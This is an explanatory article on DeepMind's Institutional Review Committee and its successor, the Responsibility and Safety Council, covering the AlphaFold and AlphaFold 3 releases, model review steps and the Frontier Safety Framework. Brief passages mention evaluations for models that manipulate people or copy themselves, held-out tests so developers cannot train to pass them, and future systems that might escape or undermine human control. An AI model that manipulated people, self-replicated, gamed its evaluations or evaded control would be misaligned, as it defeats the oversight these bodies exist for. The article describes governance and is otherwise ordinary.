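# DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee and Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council

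## What was the Institutional Review Committee, and who sat on it?

The Institutional Review Committee was an internal group that reviewed DeepMind's research for ethical and safety risks. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, a British AI laboratory, in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In April 2023 Google combined it with the Brain team of Google Research to form Google DeepMind, and by October of that year the new unit had described an internal review body called the Responsibility and Safety Council. Hassabis led the laboratory throughout these changes. He moved from chief executive to chairman in August 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

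Almost everything public about the committee comes from DeepMind itself, mainly from two posts that its executives put on the company's website in 2022.

### Why a laboratory would review its own research

AI research can reach the public quickly. Researchers published early work on generating images from written descriptions in 2020 and 2021, and less than a year later companies were selling the service, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022), a report on how institutions review AI research. A laboratory cannot take back knowledge after publishing a paper or releasing code, so its best chance to change a project or withhold part of it comes before publication.

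University research ethics committees, which Americans call institutional review boards, have had the power since the 1960s to refuse a proposal until the researchers change it. They usually review a proposal once, before the work starts, and mostly consider how the researchers will treat the people they study, such as whether those people give informed consent and who will see their data. A team that trains a model on publicly available data often needs no approval, even if the finished model might later affect people who took no part in the research.

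In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and Levi (2021) described the same gap at Stanford University and a second review they and their colleagues built to fill it. Researchers there must work through their project's effects on society with a panel before they can receive money from one of the university's major AI grant programmes. In surveys and interviews, 58% of researchers who went through the process felt it had influenced the design of their project.

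DeepMind's committee belongs to this newer kind. In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023), who works at Google DeepMind, listed it alongside Stanford's panel and a Microsoft programme as an ethics body outside the institutional review board system. The name is confusing because DeepMind also had a committee that did follow the university model. Paterson and Hawkins (2022), in *Best practices for data enrichment*, called it the Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee and explained that it oversaw experiments on people, such as studies of how they make decisions alongside an AI system. Jindal (2022), in *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at an AI Developer*, noted that its chair came from outside the company. The Institutional Review Committee considered all the other effects that a piece of research might have on the world.

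### What the committee did

The fullest account is *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022), a September post about AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins. According to the post, the committee met every two weeks to evaluate DeepMind's projects, papers and collaborations. Its reviewers looked for ways to spread the benefits of a technology more widely, suggested research or applications that DeepMind should change or slow down, and identified projects on which the company should consult outsiders.

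These powers are advisory. A university committee can refuse approval, but Kavukcuoglu and colleagues did not write that DeepMind's committee could stop a project or block a paper. The only formal act they described is that it "endorsed" the set of AlphaFold releases. It may have had a veto that they did not mention, or it may have had none, leaving senior managers free to overrule it.

The committee looked at projects as well as papers, so it could in principle see work long before anyone wrote it up. Colin Murdoch, then DeepMind's chief business officer, made a similar point at a London conference in 2022. Asked what the company had learned from an earlier dispute over patient data, he said DeepMind needed to be able to review its work "when we start projects", according to IoT World Today's *AI Summit 2022* (2022), though he did not mention the committee by name.

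How projects reached the committee is not public. Jindal put DeepMind's staff at more than 1,000 in 2022, and a group that meets about 26 times a year could hardly have examined all their work, so projects must have been filtered first. The Responsible Development and Innovation team may have done this. Jindal described its job as assessing what DeepMind's research would mean for society and holding the company to its commitments, but did not connect the team to the committee, so this is a guess.

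Besides reviewing research, the committee oversaw DeepMind's human rights policy, according to the 2023 paper *How to design an AI ethics board*.

### The Operating Principles

DeepMind's written standard was a list of ten Operating Principles. The first six commit DeepMind to social benefit, scientific excellence and integrity, safety and ethics, accountability to people, sharing knowledge responsibly, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Most are broad enough that two reasonable reviewers could apply them to the same paper and disagree. Under safety and ethics, for example, Paterson and Hawkins cited a promise to uphold best practices, including on fairness and privacy, to avoid unintended outcomes that create risks of harm.

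The last four items name work that DeepMind would not pursue. Their headings match four exclusions that Google adopted for the whole company in 2018, and Google's *AI Principles* give the fuller wording:

- **Overall harm.** Google ruled out technologies that cause or are likely to cause it. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and would then add safety constraints.
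- **Weapons.** The exclusion also took in other technologies whose main purpose or use is to injure people or directly help someone to do so.
- **Surveillance.** Google excluded only technologies that gather or use information in ways "violating internationally accepted norms".
- **Breaches of law and rights.** This covered technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

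It seems likely that DeepMind's versions carried the same conditions, since Kavukcuoglu and colleagues called the two sets of principles consistent. If so, the exclusions settled few cases by themselves. They would rule out a missile guidance system, but a protein predictor that might one day help someone design a toxin would fall under overall harm, where the reviewers had to weigh benefits against risks.

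Kavukcuoglu and colleagues also wrote that the principles had been central to DeepMind's decisions since its founding, while the company continued to refine them. The four exclusions follow Google's 2018 text so closely that they probably took their 2022 form much later than 2010, unless Google borrowed from DeepMind. In February 2025 Google removed its own version of the exclusions from its company-wide principles, and Human Rights Watch (2025) objected that red lines on weapons and surveillance no longer applied.

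### Who sat on it

DeepMind described the committee's members only by profession. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote that machine learning researchers, ethicists, safety experts, engineers, security experts and policy professionals rotated through the reviews. They did not say how many seats there were or how long a term lasted. DeepMind does not appear to have published a list of members or named a chair, and no known press report or staff biography provides this information.

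Koray Kavukcuoglu, Pushmeet Kohli, Lila Ibrahim, Dawn Bloxwich and Sasha Brown wrote the September 2022 post, but nothing in it suggests that they made up the committee. They used "we" for DeepMind as a whole and described the committee from the outside.

Ibrahim is a partial exception. Four months earlier, in *Building a culture of pioneering responsibly* (Ibrahim, 2022), she wrote that one of her first initiatives after joining DeepMind as chief operating officer in 2018 was to formalise a "multidisciplinary leadership group" that advised on the risks and social impact of the company's research. She gave the group no name or specific objective until "we'd met several times", because she wanted people to talk candidly first about what responsibility meant to them.

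This sounds like an early form of the Institutional Review Committee, with the same purpose and a similar mix of disciplines. But Ibrahim did not use the committee's name, and a leadership group suggests a fixed set of senior managers, whereas the September post describes rotating specialists. The leadership group could have become the committee or sat above it. If the two were the same body, Ibrahim is the only person known from public documents to have attended its meetings, and only the early ones.

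Such secrecy is common in the industry. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that many corporate ethics committees for AI research publish neither their processes nor their decisions, and bind outside experts with strict non-disclosure agreements. DeepMind was more open about AlphaFold, but without the reviewers' names, outsiders can't tell whether they were judging their own projects or their managers' projects. McKee's guidelines for research on human participants set a much higher standard, under which reviewers should have no tie to the research and no financial stake in its outcome, and some should come from the community.

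### When it began

The evidence suggests that the committee started in 2018 or 2019. In October 2023 Google DeepMind stated that its review council had been meeting for more than five years. That count must include the committee's meetings, so the first took place by October 2018. This fits Ibrahim's account, in which she arrived in 2018 and began working on the group soon afterwards. Her use of the word "formalising" suggests that a looser version already existed when she arrived.

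McKee, however, wrote that the company established the committee in 2019, citing DeepMind's human rights policy. The two dates are consistent if the group met for some months without a name, as Ibrahim described, and became the Institutional Review Committee in 2019. Alternatively, someone may have confused it with the separate committee for experiments on people, which Paterson and Hawkins, writing in November 2022, dated to "over three years ago", also about 2019. The first explanation is more likely, but no public document confirms it.

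### Bodies that people confuse with the committee

DeepMind and Google set up several ethics bodies in these years, and press reports often call more than one of them "DeepMind's ethics board".

Strictly, the Institutional Review Committee was the board that Google agreed to create when it bought DeepMind in 2014. Its membership stayed secret, although Hassabis told a journalist in 2016 that the names would probably come out "shortly". The journalist's article, excerpted by the blog pbokelly (2016), described the members only as philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople. TechCentral.ie's *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* (2017) repeated the Guardian's complaint that DeepMind would not confirm whether the board had officially met.

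That board's subject was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, Suleyman said in 2017. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* reported his remarks and put the technology 10 to 30 years off. The Economist's magazine 1843 later reported that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale, which gave the board sole control of any such system DeepMind might build. The story of the agreement rests on one unnamed person familiar with the deal. All three founders were rumoured to be on the board, according to 9to5Google's summary of the article. Even if the report is accurate, overseeing a future technology has little in common with the work of the Institutional Review Committee, which reads papers every fortnight.

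DeepMind launched a research unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society, in October 2017. DeepMind (2017) announced that the unit would conduct and fund interdisciplinary work on AI's consequences for society, with advice from a group of independent fellows. Quartz counted six fellows and eight full-time researchers at the start, and saw no sign that they would examine DeepMind's own projects. DeepMind's later *Safety and Ethics* page describes the unit in more practical terms, with ethicists and policy researchers working closely with the AI researchers to find ways to reduce risk. Some of these ethicists and policy researchers may well have served on the committee, though there is no record of it.

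The most open of these bodies was the panel that reviewed DeepMind Health, the division that built Streams, an app that alerts hospital staff to patients with acute kidney injury. DeepMind announced the panel together with the division in February 2016. The panel had nine unaffiliated reviewers under Julian Huppert, and DeepMind published their names. According to the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), the reviewers signed no non-disclosure agreements and could commission outside analysis at the company's expense, and DeepMind's only condition was that they publish a report every year. In 2017, while the panel was in place, the British data protection regulator found that the Royal Free, the London hospital trust that first used Streams, had broken the law through its work with DeepMind.

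In November 2018 DeepMind announced that it was transferring its health division to Google, which ended the panel, Research Professional News reported. Slashdot's *Google Quietly Disbanded Another AI Review Board Following Disagreements* quoted an April 2019 Wall Street Journal story that said there had been persistent disagreements over the panel's effectiveness. At about the time the Institutional Review Committee was taking shape inside DeepMind, the company lost the one review body whose members could speak freely in public.

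Google also had its own review body, the Advanced Technology Review Council. DeepMind's founders had spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, at one point something like a non-profit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google refused, and in late April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that the talks were over. Parmy Olson broke the story in the Wall Street Journal that May, and The Verge summarised it in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. Olson reported that the council, an ethics board "staffed mostly by senior Google executives", would oversee DeepMind's future work. Google said that Suleyman was on it, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021).

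A DeepMind spokesperson replied that the laboratory had both "operational autonomy" and Alphabet's full support. The Verge did not mention the Institutional Review Committee, which by then had been operating for at least two years. It is unclear whether the Google executives reviewed cases that the committee referred to them or chose cases themselves.

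## How did DeepMind decide how to release AlphaFold?

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells. Each is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. According to the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), the structure of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, helped researchers understand how a single mutation causes sickle-cell anaemia. Finding one structure by experiment often takes a year or more, and in 60 years scientists had determined only about 180,000. AlphaFold predicts a structure from the amino acid sequence alone, usually within minutes.

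DeepMind had reasons to hesitate before releasing AlphaFold to everyone. Someone might use it to study how to make a toxin or a virus more dangerous. A wrong prediction can look as convincing as a right one, so a biologist could waste months on experiments based on an error. Well-funded laboratories were also likely to gain more from the predictions than poor ones, which would widen the gap between them.

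### The analysis before CASP

Every two years, research groups test their prediction methods at CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction. They predict structures that other scientists have only just found by experiment, so nobody can look up the answers. According to Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, DeepMind realised while preparing for the 2020 round that its new version of AlphaFold might solve protein structure prediction. Staff began to analyse how it could speed up biology, what unintended consequences it might have and how to share it responsibly.

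Many of these questions lay outside DeepMind's expertise, so the company consulted more than 30 people who worked on biology, biosecurity, bioethics, human rights and other subjects. It does not appear to have named them or published their advice. Hassabis (2024) called them "biosecurity & bioethics experts" on a slide in his Nobel lecture, but the 2022 account also included biologists and human rights specialists, so it is unclear how many of them could judge whether AlphaFold would help someone build a weapon.

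### Would it make harm easier?

DeepMind was initially cautious about both accidents and deliberate misuse, including what people might do by combining AlphaFold with other technologies. But the experts thought AlphaFold would not make it "meaningfully easier" to cause harm with proteins, because many practical barriers would remain. Many of the experts argued that free and widespread access would do the most good. They also said that future advances would need their own careful evaluation.

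Kavukcuoglu and colleagues did not list the barriers. A later company paper about AlphaFold's successor, *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024), suggests what they may have been. AlphaFold predicts the shape of a molecule the user already has in mind and cannot design a new one. Public databases already held structures of proteins from viruses and other pathogens. Some specialists think that, even with AI tools that can design proteins, an attacker would find it much easier to use an existing toxin than to engineer a new one.

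These are good arguments about AlphaFold itself, but weaker ones for publishing its code, because other people can modify published code to do other things. In the open letter *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues praised the 2021 code because scientists had extended it to new uses, including protein design. Biosecurity specialists worry about protein design in particular, and Griffin and colleagues acknowledged that AlphaFold had supported progress in it. In September 2022 DeepMind knew of no misuse of AlphaFold, which is mildly reassuring, though a company can't see most of what people do with code they have downloaded.

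### Confidence scores and what they cover

The experts' second theme led to the clearest change in the release. AlphaFold gives each amino acid in a chain a confidence score from 0 to 100, known as pLDDT, which estimates how well the prediction around that amino acid would match an experimental structure. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) treats scores above 90 as highly accurate. Above 70, the path of the chain is generally right. The paper warns readers not to interpret long stretches below 50 as structures.

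One of their examples shows why the score has to be local. For a protein that works as part of a larger complex, they compared AlphaFold's prediction with the experimental structure. AlphaFold predicted the compact part well, but it got the long stretch that touches the neighbouring proteins mostly wrong and gave that stretch low scores. A single score for the whole protein would have hidden the difference. In *The AlphaFold Database of Protein Structures*, a guide for biologists, David, Islam and colleagues (2022) likewise cautioned that one model can contain both accurate and poor regions.

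DeepMind had considered leaving out AlphaFold's low-confidence predictions. The outside experts persuaded it to keep them and advised it on how to present the uncertainty. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues did not explain the experts' reasoning, but the Nature paper by Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues suggests one good reason. Many proteins have "disordered" stretches with no fixed shape, and AlphaFold tends to score these low. When the researchers used the score to predict disorder, it performed about as well as the best specialised software. Biologists can therefore learn something about a protein from a low score that they could not learn from a missing prediction.

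The figures for human proteins show how much was at stake. They are easy to misread, because some count whole proteins and others count residues:

| Result for human proteins | Share | Counted in |
|---|---|---|
| Full-length prediction available | 98.5% | proteins |
| Score above 70 on at least three quarters of the chain | 43.8% | proteins |
| Score above 70 | 58.0% | residues |
| Score above 90 | 35.7% | residues |

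Fortune's report on the launch, *In giant leap for biology, DeepMind's A.I. reveals secret building blocks* (Kahn, 2021), gave the last two figures as shares of protein predictions. This made it sound as if AlphaFold had solved 58% of human proteins and failed on the rest, but the prediction for a typical protein has both confident and doubtful regions.

The two residue figures also include residues that DeepMind never ran through AlphaFold, mostly in very long proteins. A separate analysis, *The structural coverage of the human proteome before and after AlphaFold*, found that 10% of the residues in AlphaFold's human models scored between 50 and 70, and 27% below 50. A cut-off of 70 would therefore have removed more than a third of these residues, though DeepMind has not said what cut-off it had in mind.

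### Underfunded fields

The experts also warned that AlphaFold could widen disparities between scientists. Neglected tropical diseases, for example, mostly affect poorer parts of the world, and research on them is underfunded. The experts urged DeepMind to give practical help to people working on these diseases, and the company partnered with the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, a non-profit that develops medicines for Chagas disease and leishmaniasis. It also worked with the Centre for Enzyme Innovation at the University of Portsmouth on enzymes that break down plastic.

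The non-profit had a molecule that killed the leishmaniasis parasite but could not obtain an image of the protein the molecule seemed to attack. Ben Perry, who worked there, told Kahn that AlphaFold's predicted structure let his team start a new drug discovery project. DeepMind also predicted structures for organisms that the World Health Organization considered research priorities, according to *AlphaFold reveals the structure of the protein universe* (Hassabis, 2022).

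It is harder to say whether the consultation caused any of this. The non-profit was already testing predictions before the public launch, and DeepMind has not said whether the partnership came before or after the advice. *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025) reports that by late 2025 more than a million of the database's three million users were in low- and middle-income countries. This is good evidence of broad access, though user numbers can't show whether the gap between rich and poor laboratories narrowed.

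### The releases that the committee endorsed

Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote that, based on the experts' input, the Institutional Review Committee endorsed a set of releases. The first came on 15 July 2021, when Nature published the paper on AlphaFold's method and DeepMind put the code online for anyone to download. DeepMind soon added a Colab notebook, a web page where people can enter a sequence and get a predicted structure without installing anything.

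A week later Nature published the second paper, on human proteins, and DeepMind and EMBL-EBI opened the AlphaFold Protein Structure Database. It held more than 350,000 structures from humans and 20 other organisms, such as the mouse and the malaria parasite, according to EMBL-EBI's *DeepMind and EMBL release the most complete database of predicted 3D structures* (2021). The database is free and displays each structure in three dimensions, with prominent labels for high and low confidence. In July 2022 it grew from about one million structures to more than 200 million, covering nearly every protein scientists had catalogued.

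Google DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team by August 2026, but the AlphaFold database remained available, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*.

### Who made the decision

DeepMind first described the committee's role more than a year after the release, and does not appear to have published any minutes, votes or dissenting views. The post by Kavukcuoglu and colleagues mentions one rejected option, which was to leave out the uncertain predictions, and gives no date for the committee's endorsement. The date matters because, as Kahn reported, DeepMind promised in November 2020, when the CASP results came out, to make AlphaFold available to other scientists. If the committee met after that, DeepMind had already decided to share AlphaFold, and the committee was reviewing how to do it.

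According to Hassabis, DeepMind also rejected its first plan, which was a server to which scientists would send sequences one at a time, as was usual in the field. He told the interviewer Cleo Abram, in *The hardest problem AI ever solved with Google DeepMind CEO*, that he changed his mind during a 2021 meeting, which a film crew happened to record. Scientists knew of about 200 million proteins, and AlphaFold could fold one in about ten seconds. Folding them all would have taken a single machine more than 60 years, but he worked out that the computers available to DeepMind could do it in about a year. He thought this would probably also take less effort than building the server. He does not mention the committee in his account of the meeting. Scientific American likewise called the free release Hassabis's decision and wrote that it had reportedly caused friction inside Google.

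Competition may also have played a part. UW Medicine's *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all* reports that scientists had waited months for access to AlphaFold when a University of Washington group built a similar tool, RoseTTAFold, and made it free. Three days after that group posted a draft of its paper in June 2021, Hassabis announced on Twitter that DeepMind would publish open source code with its own paper. DeepMind had sent that paper to Nature in May, so RoseTTAFold cannot explain the decision to publish, but it may have led DeepMind to promise the code publicly sooner.

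Most likely, Hassabis and the AlphaFold team chose the main form of the release, the experts improved it, and the committee approved the result. The word "endorsed" fits that sequence, but it would also fit a committee that had shaped the plan from the beginning, and the public evidence does not rule that out.

### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind handled the next version, AlphaFold 3, very differently. It announced the model on 8 May 2024 with Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company spun out of DeepMind. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA and many drugs. Outsiders could use it only through a free website, for non-commercial work. At first they were limited to ten predictions a day and to small molecules from a fixed list, so they could not test a new drug of their own. Nature published the paper with pseudocode, a written outline of the algorithms,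 instead of working code.

The company published much more about its safety review than it had in 2021. Griffin and colleagues explained that a Google DeepMind team had assessed the model's risks and benefits with the AlphaFold researchers and outside experts. They concluded that it was safe to release and did not materially increase risk compared with other available prediction tools. They counted more than 50 experts over the whole history of AlphaFold. That total probably included the 30 or so from the first consultation, which would leave about 20 new ones. The website would also refuse a small number of viral protein sequences as an experiment in screening.

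Many scientists objected to the missing code. Wankowicz and colleagues argued in their letter to Nature's editors that nobody could properly check the paper's claims without it, and that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for Nature and repeatedly asked for the code without receiving it. Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News' *AlphaFold 3 Angst* reported that more than 1,000 scientists had signed the letter by the end of May.

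The company quickly relented. After the letter passed 500 signatures, researchers from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs promised to release the model for academic use within six months. They did so in November 2024, according to an update to Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* (2024). Anyone could now download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics could obtain the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and they had to request them.

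Safety does not seem to have been the main reason for withholding the code. Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that the journal considers biosecurity when deciding whether to publish a paper without its code (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024). But ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* pointed out that Google DeepMind never explicitly gave that reason. The company initially said that the website balanced access for researchers against its commercial interests, according to a Nature news story excerpted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Isomorphic Labs has since become more secretive. In February 2026 it announced a stronger model for drug discovery and kept it entirely to itself (Scientific American, *'An AlphaFold 4'*).

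By 2024 the internal review body was the Responsibility and Safety Council. Griffin and colleagues wrote that the council reviewed the risk assessment for AlphaFold 3 and "provided further feedback on the release", but they did not describe the feedback or say whether the council had discussed withholding the code. The company's statements and the press reports about the later decision to release the code do not mention the council. That decision raised another safety question, because scientists who run AlphaFold 3 on their own computers do not have to use the website that blocks viral sequences. The council may have considered this before November 2024, but there is no public record that it did.

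## How did the committee become the Responsibility and Safety Council, and how does the council work?

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Brain, the Google Research team behind Imagen, which generates images from text. The combined unit, Google DeepMind, would pursue both research breakthroughs and "transformative products". Seven months earlier, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues had written that the Operating Principles suited "a research-driven science company", and the best-known case DeepMind's review committee had considered was a tool for biologists. After the merger, reviewers would also have to deal with models that Google meant to build into its products.

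### When the name changed

Public documents show that the name changed within a period of about 13 months. DeepMind was still using "Institutional Review Committee" in September 2022. In June 2023, two months after the merger, TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety* (2023), which drew on an email interview with chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim, referred to "an internal review committee" without giving a formal name. Its list of the members' professions almost exactly matches the one in the September 2022 post. The journalist may have copied the list from there, so the article is weak evidence of the committee's makeup that June.

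Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* contains the earliest known use of the new name. Ahead of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Britain's Technology Secretary had asked the leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. They did so on 27 October 2023, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

Google DeepMind does not appear to have announced the change, and the exact date and reason are not public. The merger is the obvious explanation, but this is an inference from the timing.

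### A new name or a new body?

Google DeepMind wrote in October 2023 that the council had been meeting for more than five years, evidently counting the committee's meetings as the council's.

The company's later descriptions of the council also suggest continuity, as they seem to reuse the old description of the committee with the new name. In 2022 the committee's purpose was to help teams "pioneer responsibly and safeguard against harm". The same phrase describes the council on Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page and in *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI*, a slide presentation by the company's head of product policy and partnerships (Belias, 2024). The page also calls the council a "longstanding internal review group".

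Google DeepMind more likely renamed the committee, perhaps changing it somewhat at the same time, than created a new body. In the autumn of 2023 governments were asking AI companies how they managed risk, and a new safety council would have been an obvious thing to announce. However, the company has an interest in claiming a long record, and it could have reused the committee's description for a new body.

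The clearest difference is in the membership. In the 2022 description, experts from many disciplines rotated through the reviews, while the 2023 one described "a rotating set of Google DeepMind senior leaders" who represented different teams and functions. Read literally, the change means that managers had replaced specialists. That could make the reviews more effective, since a senior manager can assign staff to fix a problem, but also less critical, since senior managers are responsible for the company's products.

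However, the membership may not have changed at all. A senior leader can also be a security expert or a machine learning researcher, and Ibrahim had described the group she formalised in 2018 as a leadership group. The company also had reason to stress the variety of viewpoints in a blog post for other AI researchers and seniority in a letter to a government. Without a list of members from either period, outsiders can't tell whether the membership changed.

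The written standard also changed. TNW still cited DeepMind's Operating Principles in June 2023, but by October the company wrote that Google's AI Principles guided which projects it "will and will not pursue". This made little difference at the time to what the reviewers had to refuse, because both lists had the same four exclusions. The positive commitments overlapped less. Google's list had separate headings for unfair bias and privacy, while DeepMind's had headings for sharing knowledge responsibly and for diversity, equity and inclusion.

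The more important difference was who controlled the text. DeepMind had written and refined the Operating Principles itself, whereas Google could rewrite the AI Principles for the whole company and did so in 2025.

### How a model goes through review

The statement to the British government describes the process in more detail than DeepMind had in 2022. The Responsible Development and Innovation team first works with researchers to find out whether a model they want to build or update poses ethical or safety risks. If it might, the team and the developers write an Ethics and Safety Assessment, a standard document that sets out the model's risks and benefits, how they might come about and what the developers plan to do about the risks. For an image generator, it might discuss fake photographs of real people. Staff update the document during development and sometimes consult outside experts,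 as they did before releasing the AlphaFold database. The team may have prepared cases for the committee in the same way, but the company has described the arrangement only for the council.

Leading models also go through evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. In October 2023, the tests for language models covered content safety, fairness and inclusion. Google DeepMind was still developing tests for dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to manipulate people or copy itself without human help.

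Developers run some of these tests to improve a model. Other tests, called assurance evaluations, are for the people who review the model. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on a family of Google models, a group outside the development team runs the assurance evaluations on data that it keeps from the developers. Developers who knew the questions could train a model to pass the test without making it any safer. Outsiders also test some models. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had early access to Gemini 3, and Apollo Research and other independent evaluators assessed it.

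Google DeepMind acknowledged that someone has to choose what test score is "safe enough" for release, and that this is a value judgement. The council makes at least part of that judgement. Its members consider the assessment and the test results, then recommend whether the developers should continue work on the model or release it, and under what safety and ethical conditions. The developers work on safeguards during these reviews, so the council can influence a model well before launch.

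The company's example of this influence is SynthID, a tool that puts an invisible watermark in AI-generated images so that software can identify them later. It launched in August 2023 as a test version for Google Cloud customers who used Imagen. Google DeepMind wrote that the council can "act as a catalyst" for new safeguards like this one, but did not explain what the council had done in this case. The members may have insisted on a watermark or encouraged a project already under way.

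The company conceded that extreme changes to an image could defeat SynthID. By February 2025, Google required any application that generates audiovisual content to include SynthID or a similarly robust way of showing where the content came from, according to Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025).

### Who approves a release?

Later documents describe the last step, the release decision, differently. According to *Imagen 3* (2024), a technical report on a newer image generator, the council reviews a model's performance before launch "to make release decisions". According to *Gemini 2.5*, published a year later, the council gives guidance during development, reviews the assurance results and "informs release decisions". In February 2026 Google said that another body, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, "approves model releases".

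The council still existed in December 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) wrote in a post about its partnership with the UK AI Security Institute that the council monitored emerging risks and reviewed ethics and safety assessments. The simplest way to reconcile these accounts is that the council advises on a model's risks and the forum makes the final decision. If so, the Imagen 3 report either was loosely worded or described an earlier arrangement in which the council made that decision.

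### The co-chairs and the other councils

An undated Google DeepMind web page lists Ibrahim and Helen King, the company's vice president for responsibility, as the council's co-chairs. The page mentions updates to a safety framework that the company first revised in February 2025, so it probably describes the council in 2025 or later. Ibrahim had also formalised the leadership group of 2018, which is another sign of continuity. King's AI responsibility team moved from Google DeepMind to Google's global affairs division in 2026.

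Several other bodies have similar names or overlapping duties:

| Body | Part of | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Google DeepMind | Reviews research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles |
| AGI Safety Council | Google DeepMind | Works on extreme risks from future, more powerful AI |
| Launch Review forum | Google DeepMind | Approves model releases, as of 2026 |
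| Responsible AI Council | Google | Assesses new and high-risk issues in AI development and release, as of 2023 |
| Trust & Compliance Council | Google | Could approve plans for handling severe risks, as of 2025 |
| AGI Futures Council | Google and Alphabet | Advises senior management and Alphabet's board on the long-term effects of artificial general intelligence |

The AGI Safety Council is the body most easily confused with the Responsibility and Safety Council. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, leads it, and the two councils work closely together. They also seem to share some staff. An advertisement for Google DeepMind's *AGI Safety Manager* placed the job in the Responsible Development and Innovation team and listed running the AGI Safety Council's operations among its duties. Roughly, the Responsibility and Safety Council would handle an image generator that produces degrading pictures,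 and Legg's group would handle a future system that might escape human control.

In 2023 Google also had a central, company-wide team that reviewed the ethics of new AI before launch. It reviewed applications separately from the models behind them, so a chatbot built on a Google DeepMind model could go through one review for the model and another for the product. The AGI Futures Council, another company-wide body, is less involved in individual launches. Its members come from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board, and it makes recommendations on subjects such as international standards and how to spread the benefits of AI.

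### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind has separate rules for the most severe risks. In October 2023 it was considering a system that would put each advanced model in a risk category before training, based on how well its developers expected it to perform. Requests to loosen the resulting safeguards would have gone to an "expert committee", but the company did not say whether this meant the council. The Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, instead uses thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches one if, for example, it could help people carry out high-impact cyberattacks and so add to the expected harm on a severe scale.

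Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) gave the council a named role. If tests suggested that a model was nearing a threshold, staff would draw up a response plan, which could include halting the model's release or further development until they had adequate safeguards. Corporate bodies such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and/or Google's Trust & Compliance Council would then review and approve the plan. Approving a plan is a stronger power than recommending one, but the words "such as" and "and/or" left the company free to send the plan to only one of these bodies, or to a different one.

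Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (April 2026) is the newest version listed on the company's framework page. It allows the company to release a model that has reached a threshold only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. For models that might undermine human control or greatly speed up AI research, the rule also covers high-risk uses inside the company. The governance section is one short paragraph about legal, compliance and safety reviews and does not name a council.

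An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed much of the update but called the governance section thin and criticised the framework's reliance on internal judgement. The missing names make it harder for outsiders to know whom to hold responsible for a decision. They don't prove that the council lost its role, since the company may have wanted to avoid rewriting the framework whenever it reorganised.

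When reviewers judge the remaining risk from misuse, the framework allows them to consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. If one does, releasing Google's model would probably add little danger. The 2024 assessment of AlphaFold 3 made a similar comparison with other prediction tools. This reasoning is sensible for a single release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful company sets the standard for the others.

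### The 2025 change to the AI Principles

The council's standard changed in February 2025, when Google replaced its 2018 AI Principles. The 2018 version had seven objectives and the four exclusions, including those on weapons and surveillance. The new version drops the exclusions and centres on bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration.

Laurie Richardson, Google's vice president for trust and safety, gave some general reasons in the foreword to the *Responsible AI Progress Report*. She wrote that since 2018, AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people used every day, and that other companies, universities and international bodies such as the G7 had developed their own frameworks. These are good reasons to revisit a seven-year-old document, but none is specific to weapons or surveillance. Human Rights Watch objected to the loss of clear red lines in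 both areas.

The change requires the council to use judgement on some questions that used to have fixed answers. Google now describes the core of its principles as pursuing AI where the "likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". The 2018 principles also weighed benefits against risks, but they had a separate rule against weapons. In 2024, a reviewer could have rejected a proposal for a missile guidance system because of its purpose. Under the new principles, the reviewer would have to argue that its risks were too great, and a colleague could reply that national defence was a benefit.

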